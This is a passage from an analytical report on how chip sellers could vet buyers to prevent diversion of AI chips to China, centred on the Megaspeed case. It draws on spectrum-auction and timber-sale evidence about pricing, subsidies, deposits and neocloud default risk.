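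Whether that was lawful depends on the kind of transaction. US rules long allowed a company outside China to rent chips to Chinese customers, and many people in the industry thought such deals were safe. But rules introduced in 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of New York Times reporting, notes that renting is not necessarily illegal, but shipping chips for a Chinese company might be. A rental looks more like a purchase through an agent when the customer pays for the hardware in advance and holds a claim on the owner's equipment.

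### Imports and inspections

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times' reporting. Officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

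Nvidia said its inspectors had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and found all the chips where they should be. However, customs data put Megaspeed's imports at around 136,000 units, and Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

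Megaspeed's imports also looked too large for its declared data centres, according to Tom's Hardware in *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. But Megaspeed may simply have been storing chips until it had room to run them. In 2025 it was still arranging large sites in Malaysia, including 96 megawatts of capacity from the developer YTL and a proposed 100-megawatt facility for 2026. The discrepancy is good evidence that Nvidia lacked a complete count of the chips, but much weaker evidence that any left the region.

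Part of the difficulty was that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies. Megaspeed's largest recorded orders went to Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that Aivres used the name Inspur until after the blacklisting, and that Nvidia's website still lists Aivres as an "elite" partner. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of which belonged to Megaspeed.

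Purchases from Aivres may also explain how chips arrived after Nvidia's block. Speedmatrix placed its order for 249 GB300 modules with Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, the order came to 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The 17,544 chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025 were worth about $787 million, or roughly the same price per chip, so they were probably most of the July order. If so, Megaspeed could still place an order of more than $800 million with one of Nvidia's partners after Nvidia itself had stopped selling to it.

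### What remains unproven

No charges had followed by late November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement announces no charges, does not identify the rules at issue and gives no reason for Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that its listing is a mistake. Jensen Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

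The contract records do not contradict those denials, because they do not identify who used the computing power or show hardware reaching China. Singapore police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about server purchases. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed any offence relating to those declarations, partly because they had received little information from other countries.

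The most suggestive evidence of diversion comes from a data centre in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's report that a Chinese company there pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan. Bloomberg identified the rack from its serial number. The company describes itself as a service provider to Megaspeed. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the same site and described it as its largest data centre, without naming the country. But the rack came from another manufacturer, Gigabyte, which would not say who had bought it, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site.

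It is therefore too early to say that Megaspeed was wrongly accepted as a buyer under export controls. Its suppliers may have no complaint about it as a customer. A check can still be judged by whether it would have prompted the right question before most of the chips had shipped.

### Which checks would have flagged Megaspeed

| Check | Earliest likely warning | How Megaspeed could still have passed |
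|---|---|---|
| Government blacklists | 23 November 2026 | Its name was on none before then |
| Capital | End of 2023: $5.7 million in cash | From June 2024, if the seller counted Apex's deposits |
| Experience | November 2023: no known record with AI data centres | If the seller counted only the company's age, or asked again in 2025 |
| Ownership | November 2023: two changes of owner in eight months | If the seller looked only at current shareholders |
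| Source of funds | June 2024: Apex's prepayment and the pledge | If the seller accepted any customer deposit as normal |
| End user | January 2024: the agreement with Apex | Renting to Chinese firms abroad was widely thought lawful |
| Inspection | September 2024: chips still in boxes | If inspectors did not compare their count with total imports |

Screening against government lists was the least useful check. Nvidia says its policy is to strictly follow the Commerce and Treasury sanctions lists, but Megaspeed did not appear on the Entity List until about two years after the investigation began. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Washington had listed nobody since October 2025 and had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. A buyer's absence from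 the list may therefore reflect diplomacy more than its conduct.

Megaspeed would have failed a capital test at the end of 2023, when it could not pay for billions of dollars of chips, but it could have passed six months later with Apex's money. A stricter test would subtract refundable deposits, because Megaspeed might have to return them. Megaspeed would probably have failed that test, but so would an honest neocloud that relies on one rich tenant. Megaspeed's lease with YTL required a $300 million bank guarantee on a contract worth $897 million. The guarantee protects the landlord if Megaspeed stops paying rent, but it doesn't help anyone find out where the chips go.

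Whether an experience requirement would have excluded Megaspeed depends on what it measured. The company had been on Singapore's register for eight years when Nvidia made it a partner, so a minimum age would not have excluded it, but a requirement for past AI data-centre projects probably would have. By 2025 Megaspeed could point to working sites and to its status as an Nvidia partner, though another supplier that relied on that status would only have been repeating Nvidia's decision. Megaspeed's inexperience was a reason for Nvidia to start with a small order in 2023, but Nvidia could not have learned from it whom Megaspeed was buying for.

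Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership and cleared the company, saying that it was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. This matches the register, which lists Swiftdata as the owner. The register also lists the earlier owners. A Chinese gaming group was followed within months by a new and unknown company, which should have prompted someone to ask who really controlled Megaspeed. Visits to the registered offices might have raised the same question. When reporters from The Straits Times went to Megaspeed's office in October 2025, they saw no activity, and a neighbouring tenant said it had always been empty. In November 2026 they found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's address, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata.

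Control was harder to establish than ownership. Alice Huang left Megaspeed's board in November 2023, but Singapore's home ministry described her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of the police investigation that began in February 2025. Police later gave her a stern warning for playing down her role. In late 2025 Nvidia told the New York Times that she was a sales executive, which contradicted Jensen Huang's own schedule, where she was listed as Megaspeed's chairwoman. Jensen Huang has since acknowledged a personal relationship with her. It isn't known whether the relationship affected any decision about Megaspeed, but a seller should not let anyone with such a tie help vet the customer.

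A source-of-funds check would have been the most informative. If Nvidia or Aivres had asked Megaspeed in the summer of 2024 where $474 million had come from, an honest answer would have led to Apex and then to Alibaba. Most of the $4.6 billion of hardware had yet to arrive when Apex made its first payment, so the answer could still have affected most of the deliveries. Filings in the Singaporean and Malaysian registers recorded the prepayment and the pledge, so a seller did not have to rely on Megaspeed's word. The short-seller Culper Research, which stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, drew attention to the connection in May 2026.

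The answer alone would not have justified a refusal, since large customer deposits are ordinary in this business. It should have led to questions about how much of the hardware's price the deposit covered, whether Apex could take the equipment, and whether Megaspeed was free to rent the chips to anyone else. The replies would have helped show whether Megaspeed was a cloud company with a big customer or an agent buying on that customer's behalf.

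An end-user check would have identified Alibaba even sooner. If The Information is right, Nvidia already knew Alibaba was a customer and had no clear legal reason to reject it. The check began to matter more in November 2026, when new US rules started requiring licences for some overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms.

Inspections could reveal missing chips only if someone could compare the number found with the number expected. Seeing thousands of chips at one site does not account for those at other sites or in warehouses. Nvidia needed a total that included sales by Aivres and other partners, and it needed to check serial numbers so that nobody could show inspectors the same chips twice. BIS had reason to ask for such a count once its official saw the unopened boxes in September 2024. Bloomberg later did much of this comparison from outside, using commercial customs data.

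The June 2025 block shows that a correct decision can be poorly carried out. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed and only one of its seven subsidiaries, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals linked to Alibaba*. A refusal has to cover a buyer's whole group, and the seller's partners have to honour it too. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to the New York Times. It was December 2026 before Nvidia said that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

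## Setting the price and the terms of payment

Apex's deposits would probably have let Megaspeed pay its suppliers a higher price, but many small cloud companies and universities could not have paid it. The price determines which buyers stay in the market, and the payment terms determine how much of its own money each buyer risks.

### What a higher price does to the mix of buyers

Suppose 90 honest buyers each value a chip at 110, the amount it will earn them, and 10 diverters can each resell one for 150 in a country where export rules have cut off supply. At a price of 100, everyone buys, and diverters make up 10% of the customers. At 120, every honest buyer drops out but each diverter still gains 30, so all the remaining customers are diverters.

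Real buyers differ more than this. If the honest buyers' values are spread evenly between 100 and 190, about 20 of them leave at a price of 120, and the diverters' share rises only to about 12.5%. The diverters leave once the price passes 150, but by then about 50 of the 90 honest buyers have left too. Those 50 have the least profitable uses or the smallest budgets, and the seller can't judge their honesty from either.

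Smugglers also pay for shipping and forged papers, and they risk prison. If this lowered the value of a diverted chip by 45, a diverter would pay at most 105, and a price of 108 would exclude diverters while keeping the honest buyers who value a chip at 110. Price can therefore screen out diverters, but only where enforcement has already made diversion worth less than honest use.

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) analyses a similar problem that lenders face. A higher interest rate makes a bank's loans riskier because safe borrowers drop out first, and those who remain have more reason to choose risky projects.

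In a simple example, a bank lends 100, without security, to each of ten firms. Nine have projects that return 115 for certain. The tenth firm's project returns 230 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average return is also 115. At 10% interest the bank collects 110 from each safe firm and an average of 55 from the risky one, or 104.5 per loan. At 20% the safe firms would owe 120 on projects that return 115, so they stop applying. The risky firm still applies, because it keeps 110 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. The bank then collects an average of only 60 on each loan of 100. It does better to keep the rate at about 15% and turn some applicants away, even if they offer to pay more. In practice, banks seem to lend applicants less than they asked for more often than they refuse them.

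A chip seller has less reason than a bank to avoid raising its price. A bank loses money when its borrowers become riskier, but a buyer who diverts chips still pays the seller in full. Unless the law makes the seller bear some of the harm from diversion, the seller can profit from a price that drives honest buyers away.

A charge that only diverters end up paying would avoid this problem. The seller could take a deposit and return it after three years if the chip is still where it should be. At a price of 100, a diverter gains 50 before smuggling costs, so a deposit slightly above 50 would remove the gain if every diversion were detected. If only one in four were detected, the deposit would have to exceed 200, twice the price of the chip. An honest buyer would lose only the use of the money for those three years, but a small firm might be unable to raise it.

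### When the price is too low

Suppose the seller charges 100 each for chips that would sell for 130 in its own country. Anyone who gets a chip can resell it for a gain of 30, so even people with no use for chips order them. Orders exceed supply, and the seller has to ration.

Huang says Nvidia serves customers in the order they place purchase orders. This favours buyers who commit early, perhaps before they have a site or tenants. A lottery or a limit per customer gives small buyers a better chance, but a buyer can improve its odds or get around the limit by setting up several companies. Choosing buyers by merit requires vetting them.

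A low price attracts more resellers, but it does not affect what an owner does with a chip later. An owner that can earn 110 by using the chip or 150 by selling it abroad makes 40 more by selling, whatever it paid for the chip. Only penalties, checks or loyalty to the seller change that choice.

An auction removes the profit from resale at home, because it raises the price to what buyers are willing to pay. But it also favours any diverter that can pay up to 150, as well as buyers taking risks with borrowed money. Sellers that want to help small buyers can offer them discounts, reserve a quota for them or let them pay in instalments, but each of these can be abused in its own way.

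| Terms of sale | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price at market level | Buyers with the most profitable uses, lawful or not | Small honest buyers drop out |
| Posted price below market level | Whoever orders first | People order in order to resell |
| Auction | The highest bidder | Diverters and gamblers can outbid users |
| Lottery or limit per customer | Small buyers | One buyer applies through several companies |
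| Discount for small buyers | Small buyers near the margin | Large companies buy through small ones |
| Reserved quota | Small buyers, even those with low bids | Excludes buyers that could make better use of the goods |
| Instalments | Buyers short of cash | Buyers promise too much and default |

### The C-block auction

The US government combined discounts, quotas and instalments when it sold radio spectrum for mobile phones in the 1990s. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of the airwaves, to ensure that small businesses could take part. In *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Musick (2005) traced what happened to the licences.

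The FCC sold the A and B blocks of spectrum with almost no preferences. Winners paid, and all of that spectrum was available for use within months. The FCC reserved the C block, with one licence in each of 493 areas, for companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Almost all small businesses also received a 25% discount on their bids. Winners could pay 90% of the discounted price over ten years at a subsidised interest rate, with only interest due for the first six years. They therefore paid a tenth of the price up front, the same share as the gambling chip buyer in the earlier example.

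Bidding closed in May 1996 with 89 winners and just over $10 billion in bids after discounts. Two winners failed to make even their down payments. Many others could not raise the money for their instalments, and in March 1997 the FCC suspended payments for everyone. RCR Wireless reported that a rival bidder, USAirWaves, had left after nearly 30 rounds because prices were too high. Its chief executive later accused the largest winner, NextWave, of "cynically gaming" the auction. As a losing competitor, he was hardly neutral, but one would expect cheap credit to drive out bidders that intend to pay in full.

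NextWave had bid $4.74 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 and argued that the licences had been worth less than $1 billion by the time it received them (American Bankruptcy Institute, *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*). By then it had paid only about $500 million (Carolan (2002), *FCC Offers Partial Refunds for Wireless Auction*). The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned the spectrum again in 2001, when bidders offered nearly $16 billion, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in NextWave's favour (Northrop and Crowe (2003), *Supreme Court Decision in NextWave Case May Have Positive Implications*).

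In a 2004 settlement, NextWave gave back 62 of its 95 licences to clear its debt to the FCC. It sold others to Cingular for $1.4 billion, of which the FCC received $714 million, and began selling the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. That left NextWave about $3.7 billion, before legal costs and other debts, from licences on which it had paid roughly $500 million. The instalment plan had worked like an option, letting NextWave wait to see whether the spectrum became valuable while risking only a small part of the price.

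Meanwhile, licences making up 79% of the C block, measured by bandwidth multiplied by the population covered, lay unused after the 1996 sales. The FCC resold most of the returned licences in 1999, but the disputed ones, including those for Boston, Los Angeles and New York, took more than eight years to reach working phone companies. Musick cites estimates that the delay cost consumers nearly $40 billion, about four times the winning bids.

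Later sales help show which of the preferences caused earlier winners to fail. In the 1999 resale the FCC kept the quota and the discounts, abolished instalments and split many licences into smaller ones. By late 2004 none of the small winners had defaulted. The end of instalments may not be the only reason, because the FCC had also made many licences smaller and bidders had watched the earlier winners fail.

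A sale that began in August 1996 suggests that the size of the licences also mattered. The FCC offered three blocks, each with a third of the C block's bandwidth, and reserved one of them, the F block, for small firms, which could pay in instalments. It later cancelled 3% of the F block's active coverage for non-payment, compared with about 10% in the C block and none in the two unreserved blocks. Instalments therefore still led to some defaults, but far fewer when the licences were smaller. Bankruptcies tied up a further 19% of the F block, but most of that belonged to NextWave, whose much larger C-block debts would probably have bankrupted it anyway.

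Small firms in that sale paid 31% to 61% less for reserved licences than other bidders paid for comparable ones, counting discounts and cheap credit. Discounts alone reduced government receipts by only a little over 2% in the two later auctions where Musick could measure them separately.

Many small winners later sold out to larger companies. Anyone who sold a discounted licence to a large company within five years generally had to repay part of the discount, but later sales carried no penalty. By late 2004 larger companies held well over half of the F block's coverage. A seller that offers discounted chips to small firms on condition that they keep them should expect some firms to sell the chips when the condition expires.

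For a chip maker that wants to serve small buyers, the 1999 terms are a better model than the 1996 terms, which gave long vendor credit on a large order. The chip maker can sell smaller lots, perhaps at a modest discount, and require full payment for each lot.

### DISH and the small-business discount

Even without instalments, a discount for small firms can attract large ones. In an auction that ended in January 2015, the FCC offered 25% off to any bidder with average annual revenue of up to $15 million. Two bidders, Northstar and SNR, certified that they qualified. They won 702 licences, more than 40% of the total, with bids totalling over $13 billion.

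The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) reports that the FCC examined two bidders' contracts and found that DISH, a satellite-television company, had supplied about 98% of the money for their bids. DISH also owned 85% of each company and had contracted to build and run their networks. The FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies and refused them about $3.3 billion in discounts.

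Northstar and SNR had disclosed their links to DISH before the auction, but the FCC did not study their contracts until afterwards, when eight objectors also challenged the discounts. By then the two companies had outbid others. They paid $9.8 billion in full for about 500 licences, roughly what they had expected to pay for all 702, and defaulted on the other 197, including valuable ones in New York, Chicago and Boston. The FCC charged them an interim penalty of about $516 million and held them liable for any shortfall when it resold the spectrum.

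The resale took until June 2026, because the companies fought the decision in court until 2023 and the FCC's authority to hold auctions had expired by then. The resale raised $3.57 billion from 200 licences and gave only $541,250 in discounts, according to the FCC's *Auction 113*. Telco Magazine's *FCC Reaps More Than US$3.5bn From AWS-3 Spectrum Auction* reports that the three largest phone companies bought 194 of the licences. DISH's successor, EchoStar, bid until the total reached $2.9 billion, when it no longer owed a shortfall, and then won only two licences in Guam, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*. The shortfall rule therefore protected the public's revenue, but it also gave the defaulter a reason to push up the price for other bidders.

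Testing only the bidder's own revenue encouraged this arrangement, since a large company can always find or create a small one to bid for it. Anyone offering cheap chips or computing time to small firms should ask who is supplying their money before allocating anything, as Nvidia could have asked about Apex's deposits.

### Reserving sales or subsidising bids

If a seller wants to favour small buyers, a subsidy can cost less than a quota. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) compared the two using US Forest Service timber sales in California between 1982 and 1989. The data covered 1,167 sales open to all and 163 reserved for firms with no more than 500 employees.

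They built a model in which each firm first decides whether to pay to inspect a tract of forest, and then how much to bid. They used only the open sales to estimate how much firms value timber, then predicted the outcomes of the reserved ones. The predictions came within 5% of the actual number of bidders and within 2% of actual prices, which is good reason to trust the model's results on quotas.

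Reserving a timber sale for small firms reduced the Forest Service's revenue by about 5% and the total value created by the sale by 17%, because large mills could often make better use of the timber. Revenue would have fallen by 30% if more small firms had not bid once the large ones were excluded. A quota is therefore much more expensive when few additional eligible buyers would bid.

The Forest Service never tried subsidies, so Athey and colleagues simulated them. With a 6% subsidy on every sale, small firms would have won as much timber as they did under the quota, and prices would have been 4% higher and total value 2% higher. Large firms' profits would have fallen by less than 2%.

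Prices rise because subsidised small firms force large ones to bid more. Say a large firm values a tract at 120 and a small firm values it at 100. In an open auction, the large firm wins at 100, when the small firm drops out. If the small firm has to pay only 1/1.06 of its bid, it can bid up to 106, and the large firm must pay 106 to win. But if the large firm valued the tract at only 103, the small firm would win at 103 and pay about 97, so both revenue and efficiency would fall. The gains outweighed the losses in the simulation because large firms usually valued the bigger tracts much more highly than small firms did.

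The advantage depends on competitive bidding. A discount on a posted price would not push large customers to pay more, so a company that sells chips at list price would lose the revenue it discounted. Athey and colleagues also note two studies of subsidies in Californian highway contracts, where large firms had little cost advantage. One found that subsidies raised the state's costs by 3.8%, and the other found an increase of less than 1%.

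Quotas did better in the model when the seller reserved the sales where small firms were at the least disadvantage. Revenue and total value were then almost the same as with no quota. In the smallest fifth of sales by volume, small and large firms bid about the same. For computing power, this suggests reserving small blocks of rented time instead of whole clusters, which large developers can probably use more productively.

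### Diverted chips and the 2026 tariff

Spectrum and timber sales apply to chips only by analogy. They offer evidence on default, buyers acting as fronts and the cost of favouring small firms, but not on diversion abroad, because a phone licence for one country can't be used in another. To account for diversion, a seller needs to know the premium on diverted chips, which is how much more a chip sells for where export rules have cut off supply.

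The number of chips that sellers have asked to export to China is at best a rough sign of that premium. Nvidia and its rival AMD had sought licences to sell more than 3.4 million older chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. This suggests considerable unmet demand, although companies may ask for more than they expect to sell. The figures do not show the price of a smuggled chip.

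In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. According to Mondaq (2026), it covers chips in two narrow ranges of memory speed and total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. The order exempts chips for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and public bodies, among others, so the tariff mostly affects chips bound for foreign buyers. That same week BIS began to consider licences for sending Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent to China, provided that an American laboratory tested them first. Chips sold to China under these licences therefore enter the United States first and incur the tariff.

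In the earlier example, if the seller passed on the whole tariff, a licensed Chinese buyer would pay 125 for a chip that costs 100 elsewhere. As long as licensed chips were plentiful, few people would pay a smuggler 150, and the smuggler's gain would shrink from 50 to about 25. A lower tariff would reduce it further. But BIS limits these exports to less than half of the computing power that the same product supplies to American customers. Once licensed chips run out, the price can rise again. The policy also doesn't reduce the premium on newer chips. And it reduces smuggling by legally supplying Chinese companies, some of which the Pentagon links to China's military.

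The tariff screens buyers by relying on what importers say the chips are for. A smuggler can avoid the 25% that a truthful exporter pays by claiming to supply an American data centre. The exemption for start-ups could attract front companies, as the FCC's discount did, unless someone checks who is funding them. The exemptions may also be awkward for honest small buyers, because the order defines a data centre as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A small neocloud or a university would therefore have to qualify under another exemption.

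American buyers have so far paid almost none of the tariff. About $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026, mostly exempt from it (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A review that could end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since described plans for a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in America (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). If such a tariff raised the American price from 100 to 125, honest buyers who value a chip at 110 would stop buying, while a smuggler who paid the tariff would still gain 25.

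A fall in chip rents has much the same effect as a higher price. If lower rents reduced a chip's value to a neocloud from 110 to 95, the neocloud would stop buying at 100, while the price in a closed market could stay at 150. Existing owners would also be more tempted to sell, since diverting a chip would bring in 55 more than using it honestly, up from 40. A buyer that keeps ordering while rents fall may have a tenant on a long fixed-price contract, but the seller should ask to see it.

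### Token prices and free credits

Developers usually charge for API access by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. A high price per token, like a high price per chip, can keep out legitimate buyers without stopping criminals. A criminal who expects to extort millions from a hospital can afford a large bill that the hospital's security team, on a fixed budget, may be unable to pay.

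High token costs and changing access rules make it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Yet at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

Free credits lower the price barrier for chosen users. In April 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defenders (OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)). Credits are harder to abuse than cheap chips, because the developer can monitor how a recipient uses them and cancel any that remain. But the first recipients were specialist security firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, and OpenAI invited applications from teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source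 software and critical infrastructure. A two-person hospital team would struggle to meet that condition.

Being priced out of the best model may matter less than it seems. Axios quotes Phil Venables, an investor and former security chief at Google Cloud, as saying that most companies can start looking for flaws with cheaper models. The security company Aisle, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used open-source program, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one. These flaws are a single batch from one program, and the counts do not show how much effort went into each search. A lack of staff may also limit small firms more than the price of tokens does, since someone still has to check and fix whatever a model finds.

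## Checking the buyer's money and planning for default

A deposit makes a buyer careful only if the buyer stands to lose its own money. Before agreeing terms, a seller or lender therefore has to find out how much of the money belongs to the buyer, where the rest comes from, what the funder gets in return, and who takes the chips if the buyer defaults.

### Whose money is it?

A bank balance can overstate what a buyer owns. Suppose a neocloud has $100 million in its account, of which $60 million is a customer's refundable deposit and $25 million is a shareholder's loan due within a year. Only $15 million is the company's own. The seller should also subtract any cash the company has promised to other suppliers, and should ask for at least six months of bank statements, because a buyer can borrow money just before the check and repay it just after.

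The seller then traces each large payment back to someone who could plausibly have earned or lent it, such as a bank or a business with published accounts. If the money came from a newly formed company, the seller has to ask where that company got it.

The funding contract shows what the funder gets in return. Lenders normally get interest and a claim on the equipment, investors get shares, and customers that pay in advance get computing time. A seller should ask questions when a prepaying customer holds a claim on the chips, or when a lender can choose who rents them. Such terms may have an innocent explanation, but they give the funder some control over the chips that does not appear on the purchase order.

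The seller should also vet anyone with a claim on the chips, since that party may one day own them. Many countries keep public registers of these claims, which can also reveal chips that should not be there. Berlinski notes in *The Serial Number* that Bloomberg used Chinese loan filings to identify a second restricted Nvidia system at the Shanghai data centre with the pledged GB300 rack. A company had pledged this second system as collateral for a $13.5 million loan.

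### How a deposit changes the decision to walk away

Suppose a neocloud orders chips for 100, to arrive in nine months, and expects to earn 120 from them. Before they arrive, rents fall and the expected earnings drop to 80. If the neocloud has paid a non-refundable deposit of 10, it still owes 90 for chips that will earn 80, so it abandons the order. If it has paid 30, it owes only 70, so it takes the chips. It then loses 20 overall, but would have lost 30 by abandoning the order.

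Now suppose a customer supplied the 30 as advance rent. The chips will still earn 80 in total, but the neocloud has already received 30 of that and passed it to the seller. Completing the purchase would mean paying 70 to collect the remaining 50, a loss of 20. If the neocloud has no other assets from which to refund the customer, it loses nothing by defaulting.

The seller may not mind, since it keeps the 30 and can resell the chips for about 80. But the deposit is no longer evidence that the neocloud is committed to the purchase. The customer has the most to lose, so it has the most reason to rescue the deal, and it will probably want control of the chips in exchange.

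Even a deposit from the buyer's own funds will hold the buyer to an order only if it exceeds the likely fall in the chips' value before delivery. According to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7% in a few weeks from late October 2026. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a fall of about 57% in the older H100's rent between late 2023 and October 2025. If chip values follow rents, a 10% deposit might be enough for several weeks but not for a year. NextWave's 10% down payment had the same weakness.

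A former data-centre manager quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) said operators in Malaysia reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, because the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. The government now plans to charge data centres for all the power they contract for.

Sellers can also ask riskier customers for more money upfront. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites one source on a proposal for the Chinese developer Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. This would protect the data centre if the US government ended the contract, but it would not keep out a well-funded customer that the law is meant to exclude.

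### Choosing a safeguard

| Safeguard | How it works | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | The buyer keeps a set share of the price in its own funds | Gambling with a lender's money | A hidden principal can supply the funds |
| Non-refundable deposit | The seller keeps it if the buyer withdraws | Abandoned and speculative orders | A customer may have paid it |
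| Parent guarantee | The owner must pay if its subsidiary cannot | Risk-taking through an empty subsidiary | The parent may be weak, or beyond the reach of the courts |
| Liability insurance | An insurer compensates people the buyer harms | Uncompensated harm, and carelessness if the insurer inspects | It usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing |
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met | Disputes over payment and refunds | It does not show where the money came from |
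| Staged delivery | Each batch ships only after the buyer has paid for and installed the last | Over-ordering, and chips left in boxes | It is slow, and some customers need many chips at once |

The buyer should have to keep the minimum capital for as long as the risk lasts. A buyer that meets the requirement on the day of signing can pay the money out to its owners a month later, so the contract should require regular accounts and restrict such payments. In the earlier example of chips that might be worth 150 or 40, the gamble stopped being worthwhile only when the buyer had 50 of its own money at stake. A seller could require less capital for chips whose future value is more certain.

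A parent guarantee also names the parent as a backer of the purchase. A hidden principal may be willing to send money through a subsidiary but not to sign a document that a regulator could read. So if a large company funds most of a small buyer's order, the seller can ask the large company for a guarantee. A refusal gives the seller a reason to examine the relationship further, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a genuine customer of the small buyer may not want to be liable for its supplier's debts.

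Escrow is most useful for the refundable deposits described earlier, which a seller returns after several years if the chips are still in place. A small buyer might fear that the seller would find an excuse to keep the money or go bankrupt before returning it. Having an independent party hold the money removes both worries, provided the contract specifies exactly what inspection is required to release it.

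### How neoclouds pay for their chips

Most large neoclouds combine loans secured on their chips, advance payments from customers, and help from Nvidia. CoreWeave, a pioneer of chip-backed lending, raised up to $9.9 billion against its H100s, according to PC Gamer's *Startups are using Nvidia's AI GPUs as collateral to secure loans*. It could then spend some of the money on newer chips and borrow against those too. The London start-up Fluidstack later borrowed about $10 billion the same way.

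These loans become riskier when chips lose value faster than the borrower repays. Suppose a lender advances 80 against chips worth 100, and the borrower repays in equal parts over five years. After two years, the borrower still owes 48. If the chips' resale value has fallen by 57%, as H100 rents did over about that period, they are worth 43, and selling them would not cover the debt.

By late October 2026, lenders had become much more cautious. Arkady Volozh, chief executive of the neocloud Nebius, said that asset-backed finance had temporarily become unavailable and that his company was using advance payments from customers instead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*. Nebius also took a one-year, $3.5 billion loan from Citi. A seller should check when a buyer's loans mature as well as how much it owes, because a profitable company can still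 fail if nobody will refinance its debt.

Checking the source of a buyer's funds matters more as customer advances become more common. More neoclouds will pay deposits that look like Apex's, most of them for ordinary reasons.

Nvidia has promised some buyers that it will rent any computing power they cannot sell. Its promise to CoreWeave runs until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. This reassures lenders, but they should not also treat Nvidia's willingness to sell to a buyer as independent evidence that the buyer is sound, because Nvidia profits from the sale and its own promise makes the buyer look safer.

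### How likely are neoclouds to default?

Investors can insure CoreWeave's debt by buying a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company fails to meet its obligations. On 25 November 2026, five years of this insurance cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year, or $131,400 for every $1 million, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026). Insuring Alphabet's debt cost less than 1%. *KI-Schulden* puts the implied chance of a CoreWeave default at 68%.

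Analysts commonly assume that creditors will recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, so the insurer would pay the other 60%. A premium of 13.14% covers that expected loss if the chance of default is just over one in five each year, or roughly 70% over five years. But the premium also includes the insurer's reward for taking the risk, and few people trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can move the price. The true chance of default is probably lower than 68%.

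Banks' data suggest a much lower risk for neoclouds in general. Kulp reported for IT Brew that the data company Credit Benchmark put neoclouds' chance of default within a year at 4.8%. At that rate, about 22% would default within five years. CoreWeave's unusually heavy debt may explain part of the gap, and banks may be slower than traders to revise their estimates.

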